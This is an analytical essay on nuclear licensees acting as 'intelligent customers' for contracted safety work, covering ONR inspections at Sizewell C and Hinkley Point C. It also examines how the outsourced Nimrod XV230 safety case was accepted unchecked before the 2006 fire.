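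Sizewell C shows how much a licence applicant could rely on borrowed staff. ONR found that in December 2023, people from EDF Nuclear Services, a technical group that Sizewell C shared with other sites, were filling 67 of the company's 323 baseline posts. The equivalent of 21 full-time staff covered those 67 posts, or about three posts each. The company also relied on staff seconded from EDF Energy, and its two managing directors became its direct employees only in January 2024. It planned to finish moving its core safety staff onto its own payroll by April 2025.

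The secondment contract barred EDF Energy from recalling its people, and ONR judged that this gave Sizewell C much the same control as an employer would have. That seems right, at least for the risk peculiar to borrowed staff, which is that the lender takes them all back at once. A seconded engineer could still leave for another job after three to six months' notice, but so could an employee.

### Buying a safety case

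When contractors prepare a safety case, ONR expects the licensee to be able to check that the people writing it are suitably qualified, that they follow an appropriate method, and that their data and assumptions are correct. The licensee must understand the limits of the analysis and what they mean for the plant. It must be able to challenge the work and show afterwards that it did. It should also be able to lead in presenting the arguments to the regulator. This last requirement is a good test of understanding, because an engineer who has to answer an inspector's follow-up questions needs to know more than the consultant's summary.

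Suppose the owner of the oil-lubricated pump wants to replace it with a larger one that holds 200 litres of oil instead of 80. (The plant and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the questions that ONR gives its inspectors.) The design authority has to approve the change, and one of its engineers notices that the safety case relies on the wall to protect the standby pump from a fire, but is based on 80 litres of oil. The site's only fire engineer has never used specialist software for modelling fires in rooms, so the company decides to buy an analysis.

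A licensee can go wrong as early as the specification. If it asks a consultant to "assess the fire risk of the new pump", it is likely to get a standard report. In a better specification, the licensee asks whether any fire in the pump room could stop both pumps, and states which claims in the safety case the answer will support. It gives the room's dimensions and the type of oil, sets the standards for the software, and asks how the result would change if the main assumptions were wrong. It also requires the consultant to hand over the input files, so that another firm could repeat the work if the consultant's firm closed.

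When choosing a consultant, the licensee looks at the people who will do the work as well as the firm's reputation, and asks whether the firm will subcontract any of the work. Before the modelling starts, the fire engineer walks the consultant round the pump room. They agree a list of assumptions, and the consultant promises to report any change to it.

In the report, the oil leaks into a metal tray under the pump and burns there for 33 minutes, which is reassuring because the wall is certified to withstand fire for an hour. The licensee's engineer can check the burning time roughly by hand. The surface of a burning pool of oil sinks by around 3 millimetres a minute, so the burning time in minutes is roughly the depth in millimetres divided by 3. A spill of 200 litres would be 100 millimetres deep in the 2-square-metre tray and would burn for about 33 minutes, which matches the report.

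But the tray is only 60 millimetres deep. It was big enough for the old pump, and it holds 120 litres. The other 80 litres would run across the floor and cover 16 square metres if they formed a layer 5 millimetres deep. That layer would burn away in under two minutes, but until then the burning surface would be nine times as large as the consultant assumed, and the fire would give off up to nine times as much heat each second if enough air reached it. The wall would probably survive such a short fire, but the engineer knows that the power cables for the standby pump cross the ceiling of this room.

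So the licensee sends the report back. The consultant models the larger fire, and the licensee decides to fit a deeper tray and move the cables. The analysis now holds only if the tray stays empty and the pump contains no more than 200 litres, so the plant's operators write both limits into their instructions. A named person at the licensee formally accepts the report against the specification, and the design authority approves the new pump. If ONR asks, the licensee's engineer explains why the fire cannot stop both pumps. The consultant may attend the meeting to help with the details.

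### Judging the analysis and being able to do it

The engineer in this example never ran a fire model, and ONR does not require the engineer to run one. The 1999 inspectors, by contrast, asked whether staff could do the work themselves if the contractor disappeared, and when they had last done it.

ONR's present position is not quite uniform. Its list of what a design authority should know includes the ability to reproduce the design calculations if needed, but a footnote adds that a close contract with the responsible designer will normally provide this. The licensee therefore has to have the ability but may buy it, whereas the 1999 question was what remained once the seller had gone. ONR covers the loss of a designer with the contingency plan.

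The two standards would expose different mistakes. The engineer caught the overflowing tray and the cables by knowing the plant and asking sensible questions, which is what the current standard requires. If the consultant had instead entered a figure that made the wall conduct heat ten times too slowly, the report would have shown the far side staying cool, as everyone expected. The hand calculation would not have revealed the error, because it only covered how long the oil burned. Somebody who had modelled similar walls might have found the temperatures suspiciously low, so the 1999 standard is better at catching this kind of mistake.

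However, a skilled modeller who had never visited the pump room could have repeated the whole calculation, obtained the same 33 minutes, and agreed with the consultant. Being able to do the work does not guarantee knowledge of the plant, so the 1999 inspectors also wanted staff who could spot what a safety case had left out.

The current standard is the only realistic one for work that comes up too rarely to keep an in-house analyst practised. But it is easier to claim, because anyone can say they are able to judge a report, and there is no obvious date to ask for as a check.

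ONR comes close to supplying one when it asks inspectors to look for poor work by contractors and find out whether the licensee spotted it. A team that has never sent work back may have had excellent contractors, or it may have been approving whatever arrived. The licensee can also bring in outside experts to help it decide whether to accept a piece of work. A second firm might well find the error in the wall's figures, but if the two firms disagreed, the licensee would still need its own judgement to decide which to believe.

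A reasonable compromise would be for in-house specialists to do some simpler analysis regularly, as the 1999 inspectors wanted, and for the licensee to buy the rest. The specialists would then know from experience where such calculations tend to go wrong, even if they could not reproduce the most complicated ones.

### How inspectors have judged licensees

Some recent inspections show what ONR looks for in practice. Two of them concerned manufactured parts, which an inspector can examine directly, whereas it is harder to inspect whether a company understood an argument.

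The licensee building Hinkley Point C in Somerset buys tanks and vessels from Group ADF, a pressure vessel manufacturer. In February and March 2025 inspectors visited the site and the supplier to see how well the licensee was overseeing the work. They found significant shortfalls relevant to the vessels' strength, and rated the inspection amber on a scale of green, amber and red. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) covers a one-day return visit in December 2025. By then the licensee had completed seven of the actions ONR wanted and had credible plans for the two that remained open. The inspector rated the return visit green.

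The green rating came with qualifications. In one of the inspector's checks on whether people were suitably qualified, the licensee did not fully meet expectations. The licensee's own welding specialist reviewed the matter and found no technical concern, which suggests that the company did have somebody who could judge the work, though the review came after the inspector's check. The inspector recommended that a colleague test staff competence in other disciplines too. Some of the vessels were wrapped for protection, so the inspector could not see their welds. The licensee had also reported a concern about the quality of the water used in pressure tests at ADF, under the industry's rules on counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items, and an investigation was still running.

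The judgement on Sizewell C was more favourable. ONR's *Sizewell C [Site]* (2025) describes an inspection in April 2025 at the French factory where Framatome is making the station's reactor pressure vessels and steam generators. The safety case claims such high reliability for these parts that ONR expects them to be built so that they "cannot conceivably fail". Those claims hold only if the factory meets the right standard, so the licensee's supervision of Framatome is part of the safety argument. Sizewell C also had reason to take particular care, because the company building Hinkley Point C had said that quality improvements at Framatome had not reached the parts for Hinkley's second reactor.

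The inspectors looked at a steam generator in production, and at how Sizewell C checked the work and passed its requirements to the factory. They concluded that Sizewell C "was operating as an intelligent customer" and rated both licence conditions green. They also raised a formal issue at Level 4, the lowest grade, because ONR wanted Sizewell C to improve its oversight while Framatome expanded the factory and took on more workers. The inspectors had seen only a sample of the factory's work at the time, and the expansion could introduce hidden defects that a later inspection would have to find.

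A year earlier, in the licensing assessment, ONR had reviewed the same company's intelligent customer arrangements through documents and meetings. Sizewell C had set up a group to oversee its intelligent customers and was briefing its board members on the subject. It had borrowed a training course from Hinkley Point C and added its own scenarios. ONR raised two issues, one about including the guidance in the company's formal arrangements and the other about giving the training to the right people. It closed both before recommending the licence.

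Dounreay's problem is keeping the staff it has. ONR visited in May 2024, six weeks after the site introduced a new organisational structure. Managers understood the purpose of the change, but supervisors and operators were less certain. The inspectors thought it too early to give a rating, and recommended that future visits cover recruitment, retention and succession planning. In the June 2026 inspection that ended in a green rating, ONR also found minor shortfalls under Condition 36. It warned that the amount of change and planned retirements might affect the operator's ability to keep the site safe and secure, and required further assurances, including about how the site fills vacated posts.

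## How the Nimrod safety case was contracted out and accepted

In April 2001, fifteen months after HSE published its audit of British Energy, the Ministry of Defence began a safety case for the Nimrod. It paid the aircraft's manufacturer to do most of the analysis and a second company to act as independent adviser. When the work ended in March 2005, the safety case contained mistakes that an ordinary crew member could have corrected. Eighteen months later a Nimrod caught fire in flight. The safety case had listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, and the Ministry had rated that hazard "Tolerable".

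### The fire

The Nimrod was a four-engined jet derived from the Comet airliner, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown it since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand province in Afghanistan. Fire broke out about 90 seconds after it took on fuel from a tanker aircraft, according to *DesCert* (2022), a technical report on designing systems for certification. The compartment where the fire started had no fire protection, and the crew could not get into it. All 14 people on board died.

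The compartment was the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a space beside a fuel tank. A duct ran along the bottom, close to fuel pipes, carrying air from the engines at about 470°C, hot enough to ignite jet fuel without a spark. Hawker Siddeley had fitted this "cross-feed" duct in about 1969. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) account of the accident, it let a crew shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected the duct to an extra air-conditioning unit, the Supplementary Conditioning Pack (SCP), which kept the duct hot throughout a flight. In about 1989 British Aerospace permanently fitted equipment for refuelling in the air. If a tank overfilled, a valve released the surplus fuel outside the aircraft, where it could run back along the fuselage and into the dry bay through the surrounding joints.

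Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigators' work short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF Board of Inquiry spent seven months studying the remaining evidence, including photographs and recovered recording equipment, and concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on the duct. The British air accident investigators and the US Air Force Safety Center confirmed its main conclusions.

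The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to examine the wider causes. His terms of reference, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, included the safety case. He published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. It was not a statutory public inquiry, and he worked on Ministry premises with some staff on loan from the Ministry. The bacteriologist Hugh Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought that its conclusions still left no doubt about its independence.

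The Board of Inquiry had thought a tank overflow and a leak from a coupling (a joint between fuel pipes) equally likely. Haddon-Cave had new evidence and judged the overflow more likely. In either case, the fuel collected in the same bay and met the same duct, so insulating the duct properly or turning it off in flight would have protected the aircraft from both.

If the overflow explanation is right, nothing on XV230 had broken. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the official guidance for military aircraft, the valve and the duct worked as their designers intended, and the RAF had maintained the aircraft and the crew had flown it correctly. Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) called the loss "a pure technical failure", though the fault lay in where sound components were placed relative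 to one another. A mechanic checking each part against its specification would not have found it, so the Ministry was relying on a study of the whole aircraft.

### What the Ministry asked for

The Ministry's regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, after work on the Nimrod's had begun. The regulations, covered in Chapter 9 of *The Nimrod Review*, were meant to have the Ministry identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident.

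The Ministry put its Nimrod Integrated Project Team in charge of the safety case. The team was responsible for the support and airworthiness of a single type of aircraft, roughly the job that a design authority and an intelligent customer share on a nuclear site. It gave the first two phases of the safety case to BAE Systems and kept the third for itself. Its independent adviser was QinetiQ, a company that the government had formed in 2001 from most of the Ministry's own research agency. The safety case cost over £400,000, according to Pennington, citing the Review. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million.

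BAE Systems was an obvious choice because it had the design records and the engineers who knew them. But the duct, the air-conditioning unit and the refuelling equipment were the work of its predecessors, Hawker Siddeley and British Aerospace, and a designer may be slow to see faults in its own design. A customer can still rely on the designer, as ONR lets nuclear licensees do in much the same way, but it has to ask more questions.

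In practice, the project team asked for very little investigation from anyone. Haddon-Cave described the work as archaeology, because engineers dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for ways in which it was not. An engineer who looks for proof of safety will find plenty in the files of an aircraft that passed its original tests.

The project team could have set a different task, to find where fuel could reach something hot enough to light it. Engineers call the danger in the dry bay a zonal hazard, which Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, define as an unsafe interaction between systems that arises from how far apart they are. A study that goes through an aircraft system by system can miss such hazards. An analyst studying the air system finds that a duct carries hot air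 properly, another studying the fuel system finds that a valve releases surplus fuel properly, and neither has reason to mention the other's system. To find the hazard, somebody has to go through each compartment and list what is in it, what could get in, and how hot it becomes.

*DesCert* makes a related criticism, that the safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should not meet outside the engines' combustion chambers. It also expresses doubt that any evaluator would have the resources to find every flaw in an argument that fully covered every source of failure. That is a fair warning about long safety cases, but it excuses the Ministry less than it seems to, because a customer with a simple requirement in mind does not have to find every flaw. It can go straight to the compartments where fuel and heat are close together and read what the contractor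 wrote about them.

The team was also poorly equipped to question the contractor's work. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the team handed management of the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. It did not follow its own safety management plan, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the result.

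### How the work was done

Haddon-Cave judged that BAE Systems had planned and managed both its phases of the safety case badly, rushed the work and cut corners. He wrote that the case was "riddled with errors" of fact, analysis and risk rating. The Military Aviation Authority describes the most serious errors, which were very basic.

According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but that part had no such system. The error was worse than an omission, because anyone reading the entry would have thought a fire there was survivable and moved on to the next hazard.

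Another entry stated that the cross-feed duct was used only during engine start. That would have been closer to the truth before 1979, when the duct did not yet supply an air-conditioning unit. An engineer working from early design documents could easily have made this mistake, but a crew member could have quickly corrected it.

The safety case also relied on insulation to keep the duct's surface cooler than the air inside. On the real aircraft, the insulation had gaps, was missing from parts of the ducting and was in poor condition in places. A mechanic with a torch could have seen much of this wear, which would not have appeared on drawings of the aircraft.

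The safety case also left out the danger from the valve just in front of the dry bay. The RAF already knew from experience that the valve could release fuel during air-to-air refuelling, and that fuel running back along the outside of the fuselage could re-enter it further aft. Nobody had connected that experience with the list of hazards.

Aircrew and mechanics would have caught most of this, and Haddon-Cave criticised the project team for not involving them enough in BAE Systems' work. Operators at RAF Kinloss, one of the Nimrod's bases, did not know that the safety case existed. In the nuclear example, the licensee's fire engineer showed the consultant the pump room before the modelling began. If the Nimrod team had brought BAE Systems' engineers together with a flight engineer and asked when the duct was hot, it would have had the right answer within minutes, at almost no cost.

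Haddon-Cave divided the responsibility here. BAE Systems made the errors, and a competent contractor should have looked, unprompted, for people who flew the aircraft. But the Ministry employed those people and controlled their time.

### The handover

BAE Systems presented its work to the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004. By then it had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that it had not shown that they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", without a risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems made only a vague recommendation for "further work".

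This need not have been a scandal. A contractor may run out of time or lack the data to settle a question, and an unfinished safety case is still useful to its owner if the contractor discloses the gaps. The owner can pay for more analysis or restrict use of the aircraft until the gaps are closed. This is why nuclear inspectors want to see a safety case's weak points in writing.

The Ministry, however, left believing that the job was finished. In chapter 11 Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and the customer could sign it off, and that it deliberately concealed how much of the work was unresolved. He thought this raised questions about the company's ethics, and wrote that the project team and QinetiQ had been lulled into a false sense of security.

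The project team could have found the open and unclassified hazards in BAE Systems' own reports without the presenters' help, but it had not read those reports carefully. Counting the hazards required no knowledge of aircraft engineering. An intelligent customer would have asked how many were still open and which of them could destroy an aircraft, and would have wanted to see the entry for each of those before discussing a signature.

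Instead the team signed off BAE Systems' work, in circumstances that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inappropriate". A licensee buying the fire analysis in the pump example would have compared the report with the specification line by line, and a named person would have accepted it. If the Nimrod team had done the same, it would probably have noticed the "further work".

### What the independent adviser did

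The Ministry was paying QinetiQ for an independent view, which the manufacturer could not provide. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ never clarified its role. It did not check whether BAE Systems was rating risks properly or supporting its claims that they were under control. The person it sent to the critical handover meeting was inadequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

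QinetiQ's signature was arguably worse than having no adviser. If the project team had known that nobody had checked the analysis, it might have felt some need to check it. Instead, the team appeared to have confirmation from a respected technical company, and a later reader would have seen two organisations agreeing with a third.

An intelligent customer has to scrutinise its advisers as well as its main contractor. The Ministry could usefully have asked QinetiQ which reports it had read and what it had found wrong with them. Anyone who reviews a large technical report closely will find problems, even if some are trivial, so an answer of "nothing" should have prompted another question. QinetiQ had not read the reports, so it could not have given a good answer. Because the Ministry had not clearly defined QinetiQ's duties, each party could assume that checking was someone else's job, which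 made the gap easier to miss.

Haddon-Cave, as quoted by Human Factors 101, wrote that it was unfortunate that the Ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". He called the Ministry's monitoring of BAE Systems the "antonym of intelligent".

### How hazard H73 came to be "Tolerable"

Hazard H73 in the hazard log was a fire caused by the cross-feed duct and the air-conditioning unit. BAE Systems had not assessed it properly, and it was one of the hazards the company left open and unclassified when it handed over its work. The project team then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself in the third phase.

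These ratings combine the severity of an accident with its likelihood. An explosion in flight would clearly be catastrophic, so the rating for H73 depended on how likely the team thought it was. According to the trade website Army Technology, the officer who had led the team told the inquest that it had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". He said that it should have been graded higher, which would have led to further action. A BBC report of his evidence, copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, mentions a meeting in August 2004 at which the hazards were categorised. By Haddon-Cave's account, the team rated the outstanding hazards after BAE Systems had handed over its work, so H73 may have received its final rating after that meeting.

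The reasoning depended heavily on how often fuel leaked. The safety case stated that "in-service data" showed leaks from fuel pipes to be improbable, and it put the likelihood of a leaking coupling at once in a million flying hours. But service records showed about 30 coupling leaks in 1988 alone. At the claimed rate, that many leaks would take 30 million flying hours, equivalent to more than 3,000 aircraft flying day and night for a year. The RAF had a few dozen Nimrods at most. By 2006 the operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight.

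This comparison is rough. The gap is much smaller if the estimate applied to each coupling separately, because every aircraft had many couplings, and many of the leaks must have happened far from the duct. The Military Aviation Authority still considers the estimate far too optimistic. Even without knowing the right figure, a customer could have asked how many fuel leaks the fleet had had in the past year, and the RAF's own maintenance staff could have answered.

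The other errors also made the hazard look smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that the engines took 10 minutes to start and the flight lasted 10 hours. Someone who believed that the duct was hot only during starting would think it could ignite a brief leak for one-sixtieth of the flight, when it could do so for almost all of it. Someone who relied on the insulation would expect leaked fuel to meet a cooler surface, and someone who relied on the fire suppression system would expect the crew to survive a fire. An assessor who trusted all these entries might have thought that "Tolerable" overstated the risk. The rating depended on the entries, and the team had not checked them.

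Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had rated the outstanding risks on a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis", and that the fire risk from the duct was plainly not tolerable. He did not accept that the team had simply been misled.

In November 2004, four months before the project team finished the third phase of the safety case, the hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, burst. Somebody should have asked whether the safety case allowed for a failed duct, and what would have happened if there had been fuel nearby. Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call", but nobody considered what it meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. He thought a burst duct was much less likely to have caused the XV230 fire than a fuel overflow or a leaking coupling, so following up the incident might not have led directly to the true sequence of events, but it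 would have made somebody look again at H73.

Haddon-Cave concluded that if BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ had done the safety case with proper skill and care, the loss of XV230 "would have been avoided". This is more secure than most counterfactual claims because the hazard was on the list, the service data contradicted its rating, and there were ways to separate the fuel from the heat. Some doubt remains, since people can find a hazard and still fail to fix it.

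### "Outsourced its thinking"

Haddon-Cave concluded that the project team was "sloppy and complacent and outsourced its thinking". A customer can pay contractors to inspect an aircraft, run calculations and draft a report, but it still has to decide whether the result is true and complete, and whether it is willing to run the remaining risk. Haddon-Cave meant that the Nimrod team had handed over those decisions as well. It took the delivery of a report from BAE Systems as proof that the analysis was complete, and QinetiQ's presence as proof that someone had checked it.

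The history of H73 does not support reading the phrase as an argument for doing everything in-house. The Ministry's own staff gave the hazard the rating that let the aircraft go on flying with it in place, and they judged it badly.

This was partly because the team had spent three years receiving reports without studying them, and had not brought in the people who knew the aircraft. When it rated the remaining hazards, it lacked the independent knowledge to notice that the duct was always hot or that fuel leaks were common. In 1999 the nuclear inspectors had asked whether staff could do the work themselves if the contractor disappeared. The Nimrod team faced that situation when BAE Systems stopped work with 40% of the hazards open, and its poor ratings showed that it could not do the work.

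HSE also treats "corporate memory" as central to being an intelligent customer. The RAF had the relevant memory in 2004. Its records included the leaks, its staff had seen fuel re-enter the fuselage during refuelling trials or operations, and its crews used the air conditioning every day. The project team did not check the contractor's report against any of this. Unlike a company that has lost its last specialist, the Ministry still employed people who could have answered the right question.

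### Cuts, reorganisation and a good record

The project team worked in a department that had been reorganising for years. Haddon-Cave devoted chapter 13, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, to the effects, which he traced to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, a government plan for the armed forces. He credited the review with overdue reforms, but it also began a long run of savings programmes.

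The Ministry's budget fell by 3% between 2000 and 2003, and the government assumed the Ministry would find further efficiencies of 3% a year until 2004. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported equipment in service, had a "Strategic Goal" of cutting its costs by 20% in about five years and ran more than 900 cost-saving initiatives. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that officers once had to master airworthiness, but by 2004 those who wanted to get ahead had to master their budgets.

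The reorganisation moved Ministry staff, who had been grouped largely by function, such as engineering or supply, into project teams that each looked after a single type of aircraft. The management consultancy McKinsey had recommended such teams for buying equipment, and the idea spread to supporting it. A project team gives one group clear responsibility for an aircraft, but it also spreads specialists thinly and may make it harder for anyone to see a pattern across types. Haddon-Cave found that nobody had considered what fuel leaks on Harriers and Tornados might mean for the Nimrod.

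Over the same years the Ministry gave industry more and more of the work that people in uniform had traditionally done. It also removed several of its own checks. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, ended full airworthiness audits and cut a tier of senior officers from the chain through which it delegated responsibility for airworthiness. The leader of the Nimrod team said he felt "abandoned" when that tier went.

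In July 1998 a team under the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety had warned of low staffing, declining experience and falling morale in the Nimrod force, which it thought was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". The team saw a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and called for "highly attentive" management of the ageing aircraft. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate later disappeared in the reorganisation.

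Demands on the project team then grew, because the Nimrod was needed for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq and its replacement, the MRA4, was years late. Haddon-Cave thought that without those delays XV230 would probably have been retired or stripped for conversion before September 2006. The team therefore had to keep 30-year-old aircraft flying for longer than planned while supporting two wars and delivering savings. He concluded that these pressures partly explained the team's failures but did not excuse them.

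The Ministry's case closely resembles British Energy's, except that the NII was able to halt British Energy's cuts. The Ministry adopted its 20% goal in 2000, the year Licence Condition 36 took effect at nuclear sites. According to Human Factors 101's summary, Haddon-Cave found that the Ministry never fully assessed how such changes would affect airworthiness. No independent authority could make it do so.

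Pressure alone does not explain why the team neglected the safety case in particular. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this expect to learn nothing new from a safety case, so they see it as paperwork to finish as cheaply as possible.

A long record without an accident is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a particular kind of fire. If such fires happened on average once in 100,000 hours, three would be expected in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. So that record cannot rule out, with much confidence, a fire rate ten times higher than one in a million hours. Supporting the lower rate from experience alone would take about 3 million hours without a fire.

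The Nimrod had also changed over the years its service record covered, and its insulation had aged. Its permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for about 12 years when the safety case began, and in-flight refuelling was part of the most likely sequence leading to the fire on XV230. The RAF had already lost several Nimrods, including one that its crew ditched in the sea after a fire they could not put out. That accident had different causes, but it should have weakened the belief that there were no hazards left to find. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called the loss of XV230 "an accident waiting to happen".

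The coroner at the inquest had been harsher, saying that the Ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected the remark as unjustified and attributed the problems to "structure, culture, and procedure, not indifference". The history of the safety case is consistent with his view. The Ministry commissioned one before its regulations required it and paid two companies to work on it, but did not check what they had produced.

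### The replies, and the argument about 1998

The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again on behalf of the Ministry and the RAF "for the mistakes that were made", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009).

BAE Systems' first response was more guarded. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes an emailed statement that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". That may be true, given how little wreckage was recovered. But the company was criticised for gaps in its analysis, and those gaps existed whatever started the fire.

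By 29 October, the day after publication, BAE Systems had shifted its position. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how it had applied its own procedures between 2001 and 2004, and apologised unreservedly. It said it had already learnt from the mistakes, which the Board of Inquiry had first identified in 2007. The statement did not address the finding that the company had deliberately kept the number of unresolved hazards from its customer. Withholding that number was a different kind of fault from failing to follow a procedure, and it mattered more at the handover.

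QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report before answering in detail, and would "seek to learn from all that the report says". In this first reply, it neither accepted nor disputed the finding that it had signed off reports it had not read.

The campaigning website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that the Ministry had been running down its airworthiness system well before the Strategic Defence Review. It says Haddon-Cave dated the failures to 1998 without independent evidence and disregarded audits, reports, and the views of the RAF's Inspector of Flight Safety and the Chief of Defence Procurement, all of which pointed to an earlier start. It calls the evidence "irrefutable" and questions whether a proper review took place at all.

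Haddon-Cave's own chapter gives the objection some support. The airworthiness report of July 1998 endorsed the findings of surveys and visits over the previous two years, so staff were already stretched before the Strategic Defence Review could have affected them. He also wrote that the review had "intensified" the move towards outsourcing, which implies that the move was already under way. The most dangerous changes to the aircraft date from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the older, supposedly stronger system had approved them, or at least failed to stop them.

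The website's strongest claim, that Haddon-Cave knowingly left out contrary evidence, is harder to accept on a campaigner's word. But the dispute over dates matters in practice, because if the decline began in 1998, the Ministry could repair much of the damage by restoring what it had abolished since then. If the decline began earlier, or if the old system had never been good at finding hazards between aircraft systems, restoring it would leave some of the same weaknesses in place.

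The dispute over when the Ministry's engineering capability began to weaken has little effect on the account of the safety case itself. In 2004 the project team had BAE Systems' reports, which listed the open hazards, and it had access to the crews and mechanics who could have explained how the aircraft really worked.

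## What an owner loses when others write its safety case

Haddon-Cave did not think the Nimrod safety case was unusual. His Review lists twelve faults he found in military safety cases generally, and he repeated the list to nuclear engineers in 2017. ONR reproduces the list in its June 2026 guide because it considers the Review highly relevant to nuclear dutyholders.

| Fault | What Haddon-Cave meant by it |
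|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Long, repetitive reports, often padded for "invoice justification" |
| Obscure language | Wording that the people who needed the case could not follow |
| Wood for the trees | As much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones |
| Archaeology | Collections of design papers from decades ago |
| Routine outsourcing | Authors in back offices who knew little about running the equipment and might never have seen it |
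| Lack of operator input | Little or no contribution from crews and mechanics |
| Disproportionate cost | Bills far larger than the risk or modification justified |
| Ignoring age | Descriptions of the equipment as designed, without its wear |
| Compliance only | A set format that authors filled in to satisfy a rule, sometimes using secretaries |
| Audits of process | Auditors who checked the procedure and ignored the substance |
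| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Authors who set out to argue that the equipment was safe |
| Not a living document | A case that sat on a shelf, or in a database that front-line staff could not easily reach |

Only "routine outsourcing" is directly about who writes the case. But several of the other faults become more likely when an outsider writes it, because the owner misses things it cannot learn from the finished report.

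### Working out the argument

If a safety case is mainly there to assure the operator, as Lord Cullen thought, the operator gets most of that assurance while working out the argument. Before engineers can write that a seized bearing will not set the pump's oil alight, they have to find out how fast the oil heats, where the sensor is and what happens if it fails. They will probably try an argument or two that don't work. By the end, they know which assumption matters most and how little margin there is.

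A consultant who does this work learns the same things, then takes that knowledge to the next client. The owner's staff can learn a good deal by reading the report closely, but they see only the final argument, not the ones rejected along the way.

Some evidence from hospitals suggests that people learn by writing a safety case. Between 2011 and 2016, clinical teams at nine National Health Service sites wrote safety cases for parts of their own work, such as prescribing medicines to newly admitted patients, as part of a programme. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 143 interviews and the 13 safety cases the teams produced. Writing them revealed hazards the teams had not seen before. Participants particularly valued the preparatory steps, such as mapping a patient's route through the hospital, which an owner hands over when it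 hires a consultant. The study did not include hospitals that bought their safety cases, so it cannot show how much more the teams learned by writing their own than they would have by reading someone else's.

Lord Cullen heard similar views when he led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed 31 people in London in 1999. An assistant chief inspector of railways told him from personal experience that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Entec, a consultancy that Cullen commissioned to write a report, thought that employees who helped to write a case would be more committed to its arguments than those who only heard about it from managers.

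### What operators and maintainers know

Nobody writes down every way a plant differs from its drawings. Suppose the pump's temperature sensor gives false alarms in hot weather, and the night shift routinely mutes it. A mechanic who knows this has no reason to mention it to a fire analyst who asks only about oil, and the analyst doesn't think to ask because the manual describes a working sensor. If the two went through the safety argument together, the mechanic would object at the step where the sensor cuts the motor.

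Sir Clive Loader, the RAF's Commander-in-Chief of Air Command, wrote after the loss of XV230 that any review of the Nimrod safety case had to involve air and ground crews, because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety. A consultant has a professional interest in getting the answer right but does not fly on the aircraft. ONR lists authors' ignorance of the facility among the reasons a safety case may not match the real plant.

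Operators also need to learn from the case. If they had no part in writing it, they may not know which of their habits it relies on, and may change one without telling anybody. Senior rail executives told Cullen they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. Executives who expect staff to contribute little are unlikely to make a consultant spend time with them.

Insiders have blind spots too. Haddon-Cave described fuel leaks on the Nimrod as an example of "normalisation of deviance", in which people see a fault so often that they stop treating it as one. An outsider might have asked why an aircraft was leaking fuel at all. Owners therefore have good reason to involve outsiders in writing the safety case, as long as they do not leave outsiders to write it alone.

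### Noticing what is missing

In 1999 the nuclear inspectors wanted a licensee's staff to be able to find gaps in a safety case. People learn to do this partly by writing cases, because an author has to decide what to leave out. *Are Safety Cases Working?*, an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, describes seven traps, one of which he called the "imbalance of skills". Haddon-Cave thought the article should be compulsory reading. Developing a safety case and challenging its assumptions both take skill, but too often nobody involved has the skill to challenge. An owner that contracts out the writing for years makes the imbalance worse, because its staff lose the practice that would teach them what to challenge.

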